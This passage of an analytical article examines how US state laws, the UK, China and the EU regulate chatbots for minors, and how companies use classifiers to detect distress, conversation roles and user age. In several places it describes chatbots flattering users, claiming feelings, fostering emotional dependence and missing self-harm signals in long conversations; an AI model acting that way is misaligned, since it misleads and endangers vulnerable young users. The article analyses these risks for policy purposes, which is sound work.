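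But the exemption can also cover a full general assistant inside a popular app. Transformer noted that it could apply to Meta and Google, whose chatbots many people reach through other products. Teenagers already talk to their friends on social media and messaging apps, so an assistant there may be more likely to become a companion than one in a separate study app. If the student opened the same model through a tab in her messaging app, the law might no longer apply, even if all eight turns were identical.

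The bills also limited who could sue and narrowed the circumstances in which a company had to treat a user as a minor. In the strictest cases, only the state attorney general could sue. Arizona's rules for children, for example, applied only to account holders. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, called these age provisions a "technical loophole" because a company might be fairly sure that a user was a child and still not have to treat them as one.

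Google publicly supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and one of its representatives proposed changes to the Hawaii bill at a hearing. Marjorie Connolly of The Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, alleged that lobbyists were supplying legislators with full bill texts and amendments. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, replied that he had seen no model bill. He said Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it worked with lawmakers on individual provisions. Bagchi and Jaisimha both objected to the age provisions, but for opposite reasons. Bagchi argued that companies can't verify who is a minor without invading users' privacy. Neither Google nor the bills' sponsors answered Transformer's questions about the exemptions.

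The similar wording is fairly good evidence of coordination. State legislators often copy one another, but they couldn't have copied these exemptions from Oregon's law, which didn't contain them. The evidence of Google's role is weaker. Its support and proposed edits show that it tried to influence the bills, as many companies and advocacy groups do, but not that it wrote the exemption.

The industry didn't get everything it wanted either. By September, all of these states except Arizona had enacted companion-chatbot laws, though Nebraska's passed under a different bill number. Hawaii's legislature passed the bill that Google had supported, but Tobey and colleagues found no business or narrow-function exceptions in the final law. Legislators apparently removed those exceptions after March.

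In California, OpenAI helped shape a law that covers its own main product, ChatGPT. Early in 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, proposed a ballot measure on chatbots. Child-safety and civil-society groups criticized both its content and the attempt to bypass the legislature, and the sponsors halted it. According to the committee's analysis, SB 1119 built on the measure's framework. OpenAI supported the resulting law, which has no general exemption for assistants built into other services. That support may partly reflect the fact that ChatGPT is mainly a separate app and would gain less from such an exemption than Google's or Meta's assistants.

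### The burden on tutors and support tools

There are reasons for exemptions beyond the interests of large companies. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that capability-based definitions may cover tutoring tools and wellness apps even when companionship is not their main function. TechNet likewise argued that SB 1119's rules must also suit a general assistant that a 17-year-old uses for schoolwork.

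Memory helps make the student's assistant a companion under SB 243, but it also makes the assistant a better tutor. If the assistant remembers which factoring mistakes she made last week, it can choose more useful problems today. A rule that turns memory off by default prevents the remark about her best friend, but it also leaves the assistant without a record of her mistakes. In the June version of SB 1119, a parent could consent to turning memory back on, which helps children whose parents know about the setting and approve of the product.

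The June version's default time limits for children, one hour per conversation and two hours per day, also didn't distinguish between uses. They treated two hours with an artificial friend every evening, which might worry a parent, the same as two hours of algebra before an exam, which probably wouldn't. The final law also includes time limits, according to Lecher.

Other duties are much easier to defend for every chatbot, since a teenager may mention self-harm to any of them, including a math tutor. TechNet argued that SB 243's reporting and audit requirements would raise costs for general-purpose models without significantly benefiting users. The committee replied that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already detected signs of suicidal thinking and referred people to crisis services, so counting the referrals should add little work. That is a good answer for those companies.

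The answer is weaker for a small tutoring company, because under California's laws a firm with five employees has the same duties as OpenAI, even if it rents its model from OpenAI. American Innovators Network, which represents startups, argued that SB 1119's risk assessments and independent audits would impose disproportionate costs on its members. The legislature had removed an audit requirement from SB 243 after industry complaints, then brought audits back in the second law.

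California attaches both light and burdensome duties to the same definition, which is part of the difficulty. A crisis referral makes sense for almost anything that converses with the public, so a broad definition does little harm for that duty. Limits on memory and time restrict useful products, so they need better evidence that a product, or a particular use of it, creates the risk. Bills in Utah and Nebraska cover only chatbots with at least a million monthly users in order to spare small companies, but this would not help a student who needs the memory of a popular assistant.

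According to Eichen and Leong, Colorado's law applies to any publicly available conversational AI service and requires operators to use "commercially reasonable" methods to estimate users' ages. A homework tool may have to estimate the ages of adults who use it only for help with their taxes. The state's attorney general released proposed rules on August 11, 2026. Eichen and Leong read the draft as accepting largely the same estimation techniques as California, which would save companies from building two systems.

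Georgia also requires age estimation, but only where it is proportionate to the risk that users will reach features that may generate sexually explicit content. A text-only tutor with reliable filters might not have to estimate users' ages, but it would still need a crisis protocol if it met Georgia's definition of a companion.

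## Rules on what a chatbot does at any point in a conversation

A conduct rule requires or forbids a particular act by a chatbot, whatever role it is playing. An example is a ban on falsely claiming to hold a license. The most ambitious example is S9051B, the New York act on minors that Governor Hochul signed on October 28, 2026. The law firm Fox Rothschild says the act prohibits certain features for minors outright, while earlier state laws focus on safety protocols and "reasonable measures".

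Supporters of the act had role shifts in mind. In its fact sheet *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), Common Sense Media argues that children who use a chatbot for schoolwork and later turn to personal topics are more likely to take its replies as advice from a trusted friend. It cites no study for this claim, but bringing personal topics to chatbots is not rare. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) cites a RAND study in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed.

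### What New York prohibits

The act covers any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". It calls such a system a "covered AI companion", though the definition doesn't require companionship. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026), a memo from a New York employers' group, quotes nearly the same definition from an earlier draft, which used the term "advanced chatbot". Legislators changed the term but kept nearly the same products covered. The student's assistant meets the definition at turn 1.

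Under the text published by the New York State Senate, operators may not give minors design features that do any of these things "at any point" in an interaction:

- (a) suggest that the system is human, alive or has human emotions;
- (b) state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure;
- (c) present output as the system's personal opinions or as emotional appeals;
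- (d) flatter the user or behave sycophantically;
- (e) bring up the user's emotions beyond what a direct answer requires;
- (f) use health information or personal matters that the user disclosed over twelve hours ago or in an earlier session;
- (g) deceive minors about the system being a machine without feelings;
- (h) simulate companionship, or deceive minors, in some other way that the attorney general has identified by regulation;
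- (i) promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse;
- (j) encourage the user to keep the chats secret, withdraw from others or avoid help from suitable adults;
- (k) put engagement ahead of the system's safety guardrails;
- (l) produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material.

The act prohibits "design features", so it is unclear whether one bad reply would violate it. A company could argue that a single flattering message is an accident and that only a regular tendency of the product is a feature. The attorney general could answer that this reading leaves the words "at any point" with very little meaning.

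The attorney general enforces the act and can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages, restitution and the company's profits from the violation. A court can also order the company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. Such an order could cost a company far more than the fines if it trains its main model on users' conversations.

### Users of unknown age

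The restrictions apply by default to everyone in New York whose age the operator has not checked. The definition of a "covered minor" requires actual knowledge of the user's age, but an operator without that knowledge may provide the listed features only if it has also used a permitted method to determine that the user is not such a minor. The company behind the student's assistant has done no check, so all twelve restrictions apply to her even though she never states her age. They also apply to a 40-year-old who refuses the check.

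The attorney general's rules will set the permitted methods for determining a user's age. These include rules under the SAFE for Kids Act, an earlier New York law on social media feeds. If no such rules are in effect, operators must use a reasonable method and offer more than one. At least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator. A user's own statement can establish that she is a minor but not that she is an adult.

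After a successful check, all twelve restrictions lift, including the one on promoting self-harm. Other laws still apply, so child sexual abuse material remains illegal whoever the user is. But it is odd to lift the restrictions on self-harm and flattery together, because an adult may reasonably choose a flattering chatbot, while encouragement to self-harm is dangerous for adults as well as minors.

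### The student's conversation under the act

| Turn | Relevant restriction | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 1: algebra help | None | Allowed |
| 2: marking a practice test | Authority, flattery | Allowed, if the assistant just marks the answers |
| 3: course advice | Personal opinions | Depends on the wording; "I'd take the standard course" is riskier than listing reasons for it |
| 4: sympathy and a question | Human emotions, unprompted emotional content | The question about how long she has felt alone is probably prohibited; "I'm sad to hear that" probably is too |
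| 5: recalling the falling-out | Use of earlier personal matters | Prohibited |
| 6: explaining panic attacks | None; the advice to tell a parent or doctor is the opposite of (j) | Allowed |
| 7: therapy exercise | Professional relationship | Probably allowed, unless the assistant presents itself as her therapist |
| 8: another quadratic | None | Allowed |

The result for turn 5 is the clearest, and the result for turn 7 is more surprising. Common Sense Media's May fact sheet lists "unsupervised therapy" among the features the bill would prohibit, but the enacted text has no such clause. The student asked for the exercise, so its questions about her fears respond to her request. New York's act therefore probably permits the exercise and prohibits the question about loneliness, while the Illinois therapy law may do roughly the reverse.

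### Praise, authority and memory

Suppose the assistant tells the student in turn 2 that she solved question 4 correctly and set out her steps clearly. Flattery normally means excessive or insincere praise, so accurate feedback shouldn't count. Telling her that she has a brilliant mathematical mind after she scores 13 out of 20 probably would count. A tester can check praise for algebra against her answers, but it is much harder to judge whether praise for a poem, or for how she handled a quarrel, is excessive.

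CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, asked Hochul to veto the bill and quoted a narrower clause, which prohibited putting flattery or sycophancy ahead of the user's safety. The final text prohibits flattery even when it poses no danger, which makes it less clear whether ordinary encouragement is allowed.

Praise can also break the restriction on personal opinions. The Business Council gives the example of a tutor that says "I think you did a great job on that answer." This criticism of the drafting is fair, because "I think" presents the praise as an opinion. But the student would lose little, since the tutor could instead say "That's correct, and the steps are clear."

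The clause on authority is a more serious problem for tutors. Teachers are authority figures to most 16-year-olds, and marking tests is part of a teacher's job. If marking a test implied authority, the act would prohibit much AI tutoring for minors. By the same logic, any answer about taxes would imply a professional relationship with an accountant. The clause seems more likely to concern what the system conveys about its standing, as in "I'm your teacher, so trust me." A cautious company would still stop its assistant from calling itself "your personal tutor". This restriction goes well beyond the bans on false licenses, since tutors generally don't need a license.

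Memory raises a different difficulty. The falling-out with a best friend is a personal matter, but last week's factoring mistakes may not be. In the clause, "matters personal to the user" comes right after health and well-being, which suggests it covers private matters rather than every fact about her. On that reading, the assistant may remember that she mixes up plus and minus signs but may not bring up her friend. A tutor should know if a student has dyslexia, but that is probably health information, so the student might have to mention it again in every session.

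The twelve-hour limit also applies within a single session. Without this rule, a user who never started a new chat would have no "previous" session for the limit to cover. The clause is meant to stop companies from exploiting a child's secrets, but it has no exception for safety. If the student had mentioned self-harm yesterday, the assistant apparently couldn't use that today to protect her by answering more carefully, unless she raised it again.

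### The exemption for bots that cannot change the subject

New York exempts customer-service bots and tools for efficiency, research or technical assistance, but only if the operator offers them solely for that purpose and they are "unable to respond" on other topics. Like California's exemption for video game bots, this one depends partly on what the bot can discuss, so a regulator could test an airline's help bot by telling it about a divorce and checking whether it discusses the subject.

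Read literally, "unable to respond" would rule out even a polite refusal, but a court would presumably allow a reply such as "I can only help with bookings." It is harder to say how reliable the refusal has to be. The word "unable" suggests that an instruction in the system prompt may not be enough, as with game characters.

If the airline lost the exemption, it could still run the bot for everyone without age checks, as long as the bot didn't flatter passengers, claim feelings or do anything else on the list. A help page has little need for those features. A mistake about the category therefore has milder consequences under New York's act than under California's Adam's Law, which requires audits, risk assessments and age checks.

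The exemption for a business's internal purposes or employee productivity has no such limit on topics. A supermarket could give its staff a general assistant, and a 17-year-old cashier could confide in it on every break without any of the twelve restrictions applying. The problem of use-based categories recurs here, because the cashier's protection depends on who supplied the assistant.

The act has no exemption for education, so it would apply to an assistant the student got from her school just as it does to one she uses at home. The maker of a math-only tutor might argue that the tutor provides "research or technical assistance", but that is a strained description of algebra lessons.

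### Crisis referrals and timed reminders

The most common conduct rules require operators to take an action rather than avoid one. New York's 2025 law and California's SB 243 both require operators to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to crisis services. DLA Piper (2026) describes a similar duty in Connecticut that also covers imminent violence. The student's panic attacks alone do not trigger any of these duties.

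The number of people who use ChatGPT strengthens the case for applying the referral duty to general assistants. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) uses OpenAI's figures to put the number of suicide-related conversations on ChatGPT at more than a million a week. Even if only a small proportion of the people in those conversations follow up on a referral, the duty could help many people.

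The case for timed reminders is weaker. New York's 2025 law requires chatbots to remind users every three hours that they are talking to software, according to WSHU (2025), a public radio station. DLA Piper describes a Connecticut rule that requires a notice at the start and then every hour. These rules are easy to apply because they depend only on elapsed time. But the student's conversation lasts about half an hour, so she would see a notice at the start, before the algebra, and none when she began talking about her friends.

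A reminder that a chatbot is artificial may also do little for people who already know it. Fraser and colleagues cite research finding that users can know this and still become emotionally involved with the chatbot. A reminder that the system has no feelings might be more useful. In *Intimate Functionality*, McStay (2026) describes a 2025 survey of 1,009 British teenagers who use AI companions. Nearly a quarter believed that AI can feel, and 56% believed that it can genuinely think.

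### Connecticut's test of foreseeable harm

Connecticut's ban for minors depends on what a companion foreseeably "is capable of", and it covers more than mental health services. PPC Land's *Connecticut's AI bill targets companion bots, hiring tools and frontier models* lists encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating; engaging in romantic or sexual interactions; and rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, to keep them engaged. Penalties reach $25,000 per violation involving a minor.

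A company could break the law even if its chatbot never does anything on the list in a conversation with a child. If the company's own testers had got the assistant to encourage disordered eating, the company could be breaking the law by offering it to the student, even if she never discussed food with it. This is a sensible way to prevent harm before it reaches a child. New York's attorney general could also act before a violation, but would need evidence that one was about to happen.

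The word "capable" is difficult to apply because a determined user can probably get almost any general-purpose model to say something on the list, so a strict reading would keep nearly all of them away from minors. Governor Newsom vetoed California's AB 1064 over much the same concern. A court could instead ask whether the harm is foreseeable in ordinary use with the company's safeguards on. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* describes the duty as preventing the harmful conduct before offering the product to a minor, which fits this reading. It also notes that the law leaves terms such as "inappropriate emotional dependence" undefined.

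Connecticut's rule also depends on a use-case category, because it applies only to AI companions. Lawyers disagree about which products those are. Tobey and colleagues count the definition among the broad ones, which cover any bot that simulates human conversation, but Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) places it close to California's narrower one. Morrison Foerster also lists exclusions for customer-service chatbots and "narrowly tailored educational tools". The law probably wouldn't cover an app that only taught algebra, but it could cover a general assistant giving the same lesson.

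### Britain, China and the European Union

The UK government announced in June 2026 that it would ban "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s and restrict "similar intimate functionalities" on AI chatbots more widely. The restriction could cover general assistants because it applies to a function, not a type of app. But McStay points out that nobody has defined "similar intimate functionalities". If the phrase means sexual role-play, nothing in the student's conversation qualifies. If it includes emotional support, turns 4 and 5 probably qualify, and turn 7 might.

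McStay's survey supports the broader meaning. ChatGPT was the tool teenage users reported most often, at 78%, and just over half had confided something serious or important to an AI at least once. Romance and sex were the least common reasons they gave, at around 5%. However, two-thirds saw no effect on their friendships, and only 7% were withdrawing into these relationships. These figures justify covering general assistants, but they are weak grounds for prohibiting all emotional support.

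McStay proposes defining the term with a June 2026 standard from the engineering body IEEE, whose working group he chaired. The standard covers "emulated empathy", in which a system appears to show feeling and solidarity but can only detect and respond to a person's emotional state. This definition would separate "I'm hurting with you" from "That sounds hard; have you told your parents?" more usefully than a list of app types would. However, many replies fall between the two, and the standard's recommendations are voluntary unless regulators adopt them.

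China's approach combines a use-case category with conduct rules. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on human-like interactive AI, covering services that simulate human personality and engage users emotionally. The draft would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a human to take over when a user explicitly mentions suicide. Human takeover is much more demanding than a referral message. A company with hundreds of millions of users would need a large trained staff to provide it, unless the company kept its assistant from counting as human-like.

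The EU already has a conduct rule that applies to every AI system, whether or not it is high-risk. Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort a person's behavior and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It separately prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again with a threshold of significant harm. A provider can't avoid the rule by stating a harmless purpose, because the rule covers harmful effects as well as harmful objectives.

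Nothing in the student's eight turns comes close to that threshold. Article 5 might apply if the assistant used her loneliness to turn her against her parents and she came to serious harm. New York's act applies much earlier, to a single question about her feelings. The EU rule is therefore less likely to interfere with ordinary conversation, but it gives a regulator little basis to act until a case is serious.

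### Vague terms and the loss of useful tutoring

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that New York's act leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". In an extreme example, CCIA says the clause on encouraging users to "self-isolate" could prohibit basic public-health warnings. A court would probably not read it that way, since the same clause covers secrecy and avoiding help, and the obvious concern is withdrawal from other people. The terms "flattery" and "personal opinions" have no such context to narrow their meaning.

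The attorney general can issue rules to clarify the terms, and a few worked examples would settle many of the tutoring cases. This is only a partial answer because companies must comply from January 1, 2027, and clause (h) lets the attorney general add features as well as explain the existing ones.

CCIA also warns that the act would "effectively eliminate" AI tutoring that adapts to the student, which is a stronger claim than the text supports. An assistant may still explain, mark, correct and choose harder problems within a session, and it can probably remember a student's academic mistakes between sessions. It would have to lose some warmth and some memory of personal details. That could matter for children who need encouragement to keep working, and CCIA mentions special-education tools that use emotional engagement to motivate them.

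A greater risk to tutoring is that companies may find it easier to exclude minors than to redesign their products. The Business Council argues that students from poorer families, who use AI in place of a private tutor, would lose most if companies withdrew these tools. CCIA would limit the restrictions to children under 13, as in the federal law on children's online privacy. That would leave out the 16-year-old, though much of the concern behind the act was about teenagers. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reports that Assemblymember Alex Bores, a sponsor, answered the industry's opposition by citing the death of Adam Raine. The Assembly passed the bill unanimously.

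A list of prohibited acts can also fail to prevent harm that builds up through individually harmless acts. Fraser and colleagues argue that dependency and the gradual displacement of human relationships emerge from billions of everyday interactions. If the student spoke to her assistant for three hours every night and stopped seeing anyone else, each reply might still comply with New York's act. Fraser and colleagues therefore want a general duty of care for companion-chatbot companies as well as narrower rules.

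### Limits under the First Amendment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts laws that control or compel speech. No appeals court has settled how it applies to chatbot conversations. The best-known case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by the mother of a teenager who died by suicide after talking to a Character.AI chatbot. According to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, the trial court declined, at an early stage of the case in 2025, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech, but it let the company invoke its users' right to receive that output. The case later settled, according to TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), so no higher court ruled on it.

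In opposing other New York chatbot proposals, FIRE, a free-speech organization, argued that the government may not regulate chatbot speech on the grounds that it considers the speech misleading or harmful. The America First Policy Institute answers this kind of argument by saying that a state may restrict a digital product if it could restrict the offline equivalent. Both arguments are partly persuasive for New York's act because its twelve restrictions differ widely. The limit on memory governs what a company does with a child's information, which looks like product regulation. The clause on personal opinions depends on what the output expresses and is probably the hardest to defend. If a court struck it down, the act's severability clause would keep the rest in force.

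As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have challenged S9051B in court, but two other New York suits may affect it. On November 13, the technology trade group NetChoice sued over a law requiring mental-health warnings on social media (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* notes that a court has blocked a similar Colorado measure. A reminder that a chatbot is software states a plain fact, so it should be easier to defend than a disputed warning about mental health.

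NetChoice has also sued to block the SAFE for Kids Act (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*). S9051B relies partly on that act's rules for age checks. If a court blocked those rules, chatbot operators would still have to use a reasonable method of their own, but the decision could give them arguments against S9051B's age checks.

A Minnesota case raises the question of what a company must know before a state can penalize it for an AI system's output. Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make realistic nude images of people. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that the trial court refused to suspend the law in September, mainly because xAI had waited too long to sue, and that xAI appealed. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, thinks the appeal may settle what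 state of mind a company must have had to be liable. New York's act doesn't require proof that an operator intended or knew about a prohibited reply. A ruling for xAI wouldn't bind courts in New York, but an operator whose assistant had asked one unprompted question about a teenager's loneliness would cite it.

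## Detecting the role, the risk and the user's age during a conversation

A duty to refer suicidal users to a crisis service has no effect unless software detects that someone has mentioned suicide. Rules that apply only once a tutoring chatbot has started acting as a therapist, or only to users under 18, likewise depend on detecting the change of role or the user's age. Companies mostly do this with classifiers, which are models that sort text or accounts into categories.

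### From a message to a response

Suppose a company wants its assistant to take extra care in therapy-like conversations. When the student describes her panic attacks in turn 6, a classifier scores either that message alone or a window of recent turns, say at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the score is above the company's threshold, the system acts, for example by showing a crisis message, passing the conversation to a stricter model, or switching off a feature such as memory. It may also record the flag, which the company or a regulator can check later.

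A lower threshold catches more risky conversations but also flags more harmless ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The best threshold depends on what the system does after flagging a conversation. A user can dismiss a needless banner with a click, but a needless alert to a teenager's parents could do real damage at home, so a company should want stronger evidence before sending one.

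### What companies have deployed

In December 2025, Anthropic described a small model that scans conversations on Claude.ai for possible suicidal thoughts, and for fiction about suicide or self-harm. If it flags one, a banner offers the user helplines. A novelist and a person in crisis may therefore see the same banner. Anthropic accepts this because it would rather offer support needlessly than miss someone who could use it, as it explains in *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*. Its protocol on suicide and self-harm also covers users who want to help somebody else in distress.

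The banner comes from a separate detection system, so it can appear even if Claude has taken on an unsuitable role. Classifiers can also change Claude's reply, because Anthropic can automatically add instructions to the system prompt when one flags a message. Anthropic gives the example of a user who seems to be making spam or malware, but a company could use the same method to add a reminder that an assistant isn't a therapist.

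OpenAI switches models instead. It announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Reasoning models spend longer working through the context before they answer, and in OpenAI's tests they followed safety guidelines more consistently. The student could therefore get her answers in turns 5 and 6 from different models in the same chat, and anyone classifying the model used in that conversation would have to classify both.

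OpenAI adds human review for the most serious cases. Its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults nominate a friend or relative. If automated monitoring finds signs of serious self-harm risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. Trained reviewers, who aim to look at the case in under an hour, then decide whether to send the contact a short alert.

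All of these systems detect danger rather than the role the model is playing. The panic attacks in turn 6 might trigger one of them, but the therapy exercise in turn 7 probably would not, because it is calm and mentions no self-harm. The closest thing to a role detector is a homework feature described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), which is meant to recognize when a teenager is trying to take a shortcut on an assignment and redirect them to step-by-step tutoring.

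In these accounts, neither company gives error rates for its distress classifiers. Anthropic reports how often its models reply appropriately, which doesn't measure the classifiers' accuracy. OpenAI explains the trade-off between false alarms and missed cases but gives no figure for either.

Outside tests have found cases that ChatGPT's alerts to parents missed. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes tests by Common Sense Media, whose testers posed as teenagers on accounts linked to a parent. On new accounts, the parent got no alert even after an hour of talk about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder. The wider testing produced four alerts, all from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI later disclosed that alerts can take several hours to activate on a newly linked account, which may explain some of the failures,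 but the testers also saw failures well after that. The tests don't give a miss rate for ordinary users, and Common Sense Media is campaigning for ChatGPT to become 18+, but an hour of explicit talk about self-harm should be easy to detect.

### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that its training should have prevented. OpenAI also reported that classifiers had underestimated how serious some content was and failed to block it. Fixing one problem doesn't necessarily fix the other. A classifier that reads only the latest message needn't get worse as the chat grows, but it can miss a risk that is spread over many messages.

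Two months later, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described training that helps the model connect a request with earlier warning signs. It also introduced "safety summaries", which are short notes about serious risks. The system can carry these notes from one chat to another for a limited time.

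According to OpenAI, safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% where the risk was to other people. When the warning signs were spread over separate chats, the gains on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, were 39% and 52%. OpenAI doesn't give the starting points. A 50% improvement could mean going from 40% to 60% safe responses, which leaves 40% unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which leaves 10% unsafe. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factuality, so some presumably contain mistakes that could affect later chats.

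### Why many alarms are false

Suppose that 2% of 1,000,000 sessions become therapy-like, and that a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would flag 18,000 of the 20,000 therapy-like sessions and miss 2,000. It would also wrongly flag 19,600 other sessions, so only about 48% of its 37,600 flags would be correct.

In general, if *p* is the share of sessions that are therapy-like, *r* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of other sessions that it wrongly flags, then

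$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

With the same detector, the result depends heavily on *p*:

| Share of sessions that are therapy-like | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90,000 | 18,000 | 83% |
| 2% | 18,000 | 19,600 | 48% |
| 0.5% | 4,500 | 19,900 | 18% |
| 0.15% | 1,350 | 19,970 | 6% |

The last row roughly matches the most serious risks. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The shares of sessions are probably lower. Even if the share of sessions were 0.15%, the detector could wrongly flag only about one ordinary session in 740, instead of one in 50, for half its alarms to be right.

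A detector whose alarms are right 6% of the time may be good enough for showing a banner, but it is too unreliable for alerting parents or banning an account, so it makes sense for a person to check first. But at five minutes per alarm, checking the 37,600 alarms per million sessions in the 2% example would take one reviewer about 390 eight-hour days.

### When stricter treatment starts and ends

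A rule that follows the conversation has to specify how many turns may pass before a duty applies. The student's conversation contains one turn of therapy, so a duty that applied only after three therapy-like turns in a row would probably never apply to her. A duty that applied at the first sign of therapy would cover her by turn 6, but it would also cover a student who asked about panic attacks for a biology report.

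Acting on single messages also produces more false alarms in longer sessions. If its errors are independent, a detector that wrongly flags 0.25% of ordinary messages would flag about 2% of ordinary eight-turn sessions and about 12% of fifty-turn ones. Waiting for a second sign would remove many of these false alarms.

A sensible rule could forbid any delay after an explicit mention of suicide but allow a few turns for therapy-like talk, where waiting does less harm. It should count the turns from when the evidence appears. If the count started when the company's detector flagged it, a worse detector would give the company more time.

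The rule must also specify whether stricter treatment continues when the student returns to algebra in turn 8. Under OpenAI's routing in September 2025, it probably wouldn't, and the quadratic would go back to the ordinary model. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that routing happens "on a per-message basis" and that any switch is temporary.

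This is convenient for the student, but a harmless-looking message can mean something else after a disclosure. If a user who had just described feeling hopeless asked how much of a common painkiller is dangerous, a system that judged the question alone might treat it as homework. But if one sad remark made the assistant more guarded for the rest of the evening, users would soon learn not to make such remarks.

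The assistant can avoid most of this conflict by keeping the information but not the restrictions. It could set the next quadratic as usual but take the earlier turns into account if she asked about painkillers. OpenAI's safety summaries work similarly between chats. In the company's tests, ordinary replies were broadly comparable with and without the summaries, and users showed no meaningful preference for replies without them. From January 2027, however, New York's limit on using what minors disclosed in earlier sessions may rule out such summaries for teenagers.

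### Sorting users by age

A company can avoid detecting roles if it applies stricter rules to everyone under a certain age. In ChatGPT for Teens, the model should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. These rules apply to the student in every turn, whether the model is acting as her tutor or her friend.

But the company then has to know the user's age. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), ChatGPT uses signals such as stated age, account history and the times of day the user is active to estimate whether an account belongs to a minor. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics the user discusses. When the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT defaults to the safer version.

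OpenAI gives no error rate on either page. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder paired this rate with a figure of roughly 100 million weekly users under 18. If the rate held for all of them, the system would treat about 12 million minors as adults, though the number would be lower if many gave their true age at sign-up.

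TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports the opposite error, in which some adults ended up in teen mode. In February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If about 800 million of them were adults, each percentage point of adults misclassified as minors would put about 8 million adults in teen mode. OpenAI could catch more minors by lowering its threshold for classifying a user as a minor, but this would also put more adults in teen mode.

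The 12% figure dates from early 2026, and the system may have improved since. But in a later Common Sense Media test, as Fowler describes it, testers using adult accounts sent about 1,000 prompts over a week that mentioned puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never moved them to teen mode, even after they had repeatedly written that they were 13. One reply began, "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing", yet the account stayed an adult one. A week may be too short for a system that relies partly on usage patterns, but that doesn't explain why stating an age had no effect. On this evidence, the heading "Algebra II, Grade 11" in turn 2 would probably not switch the student's account to teen mode.

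A model's reply may reflect a user's age when the account does not, which could matter under laws such as SB 243, whose protections for minors depend on what the operator knows. A parent could argue that a company knows a user's age once its product has used it in an answer, and the company could respond that a model's output does not count as the company's knowledge.

On Claude, an accurate age classifier would have a harsher effect, because users must be at least 18. Anthropic flags accounts for review when users say they are younger, and disables those it confirms belong to minors. It was also developing a classifier to detect subtler signs that a user is a minor. If that classifier identified the student as a minor from her practice test, she would lose access to Claude as both an algebra tutor and a friend.

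Errors about age also last longer than errors about roles. If a per-message router misclassifies turn 6, it can still classify turn 7 correctly, but an account in the wrong age group may stay there for months.

### The privacy objection

To notice a change in turn 6, a company has to scan every user's conversation from turn 1. Many people tell chatbots things they have told no one else. A note that someone may be suicidal is sensitive health information, and in the 2% example more than half of the detector's flags would be wrong. People who know that software is looking for such signs may stop confiding in chatbots, including some who would have benefited from a referral.

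One reply is that the model already processes every message to answer it, so an automatic classifier gives no new person access. This is a good answer for a banner that leaves no record, but a much weaker one once employees read the flagged conversations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages. One member felt as if she was reading people's diaries for a living. In that case, users lose privacy and may still not get help in time.

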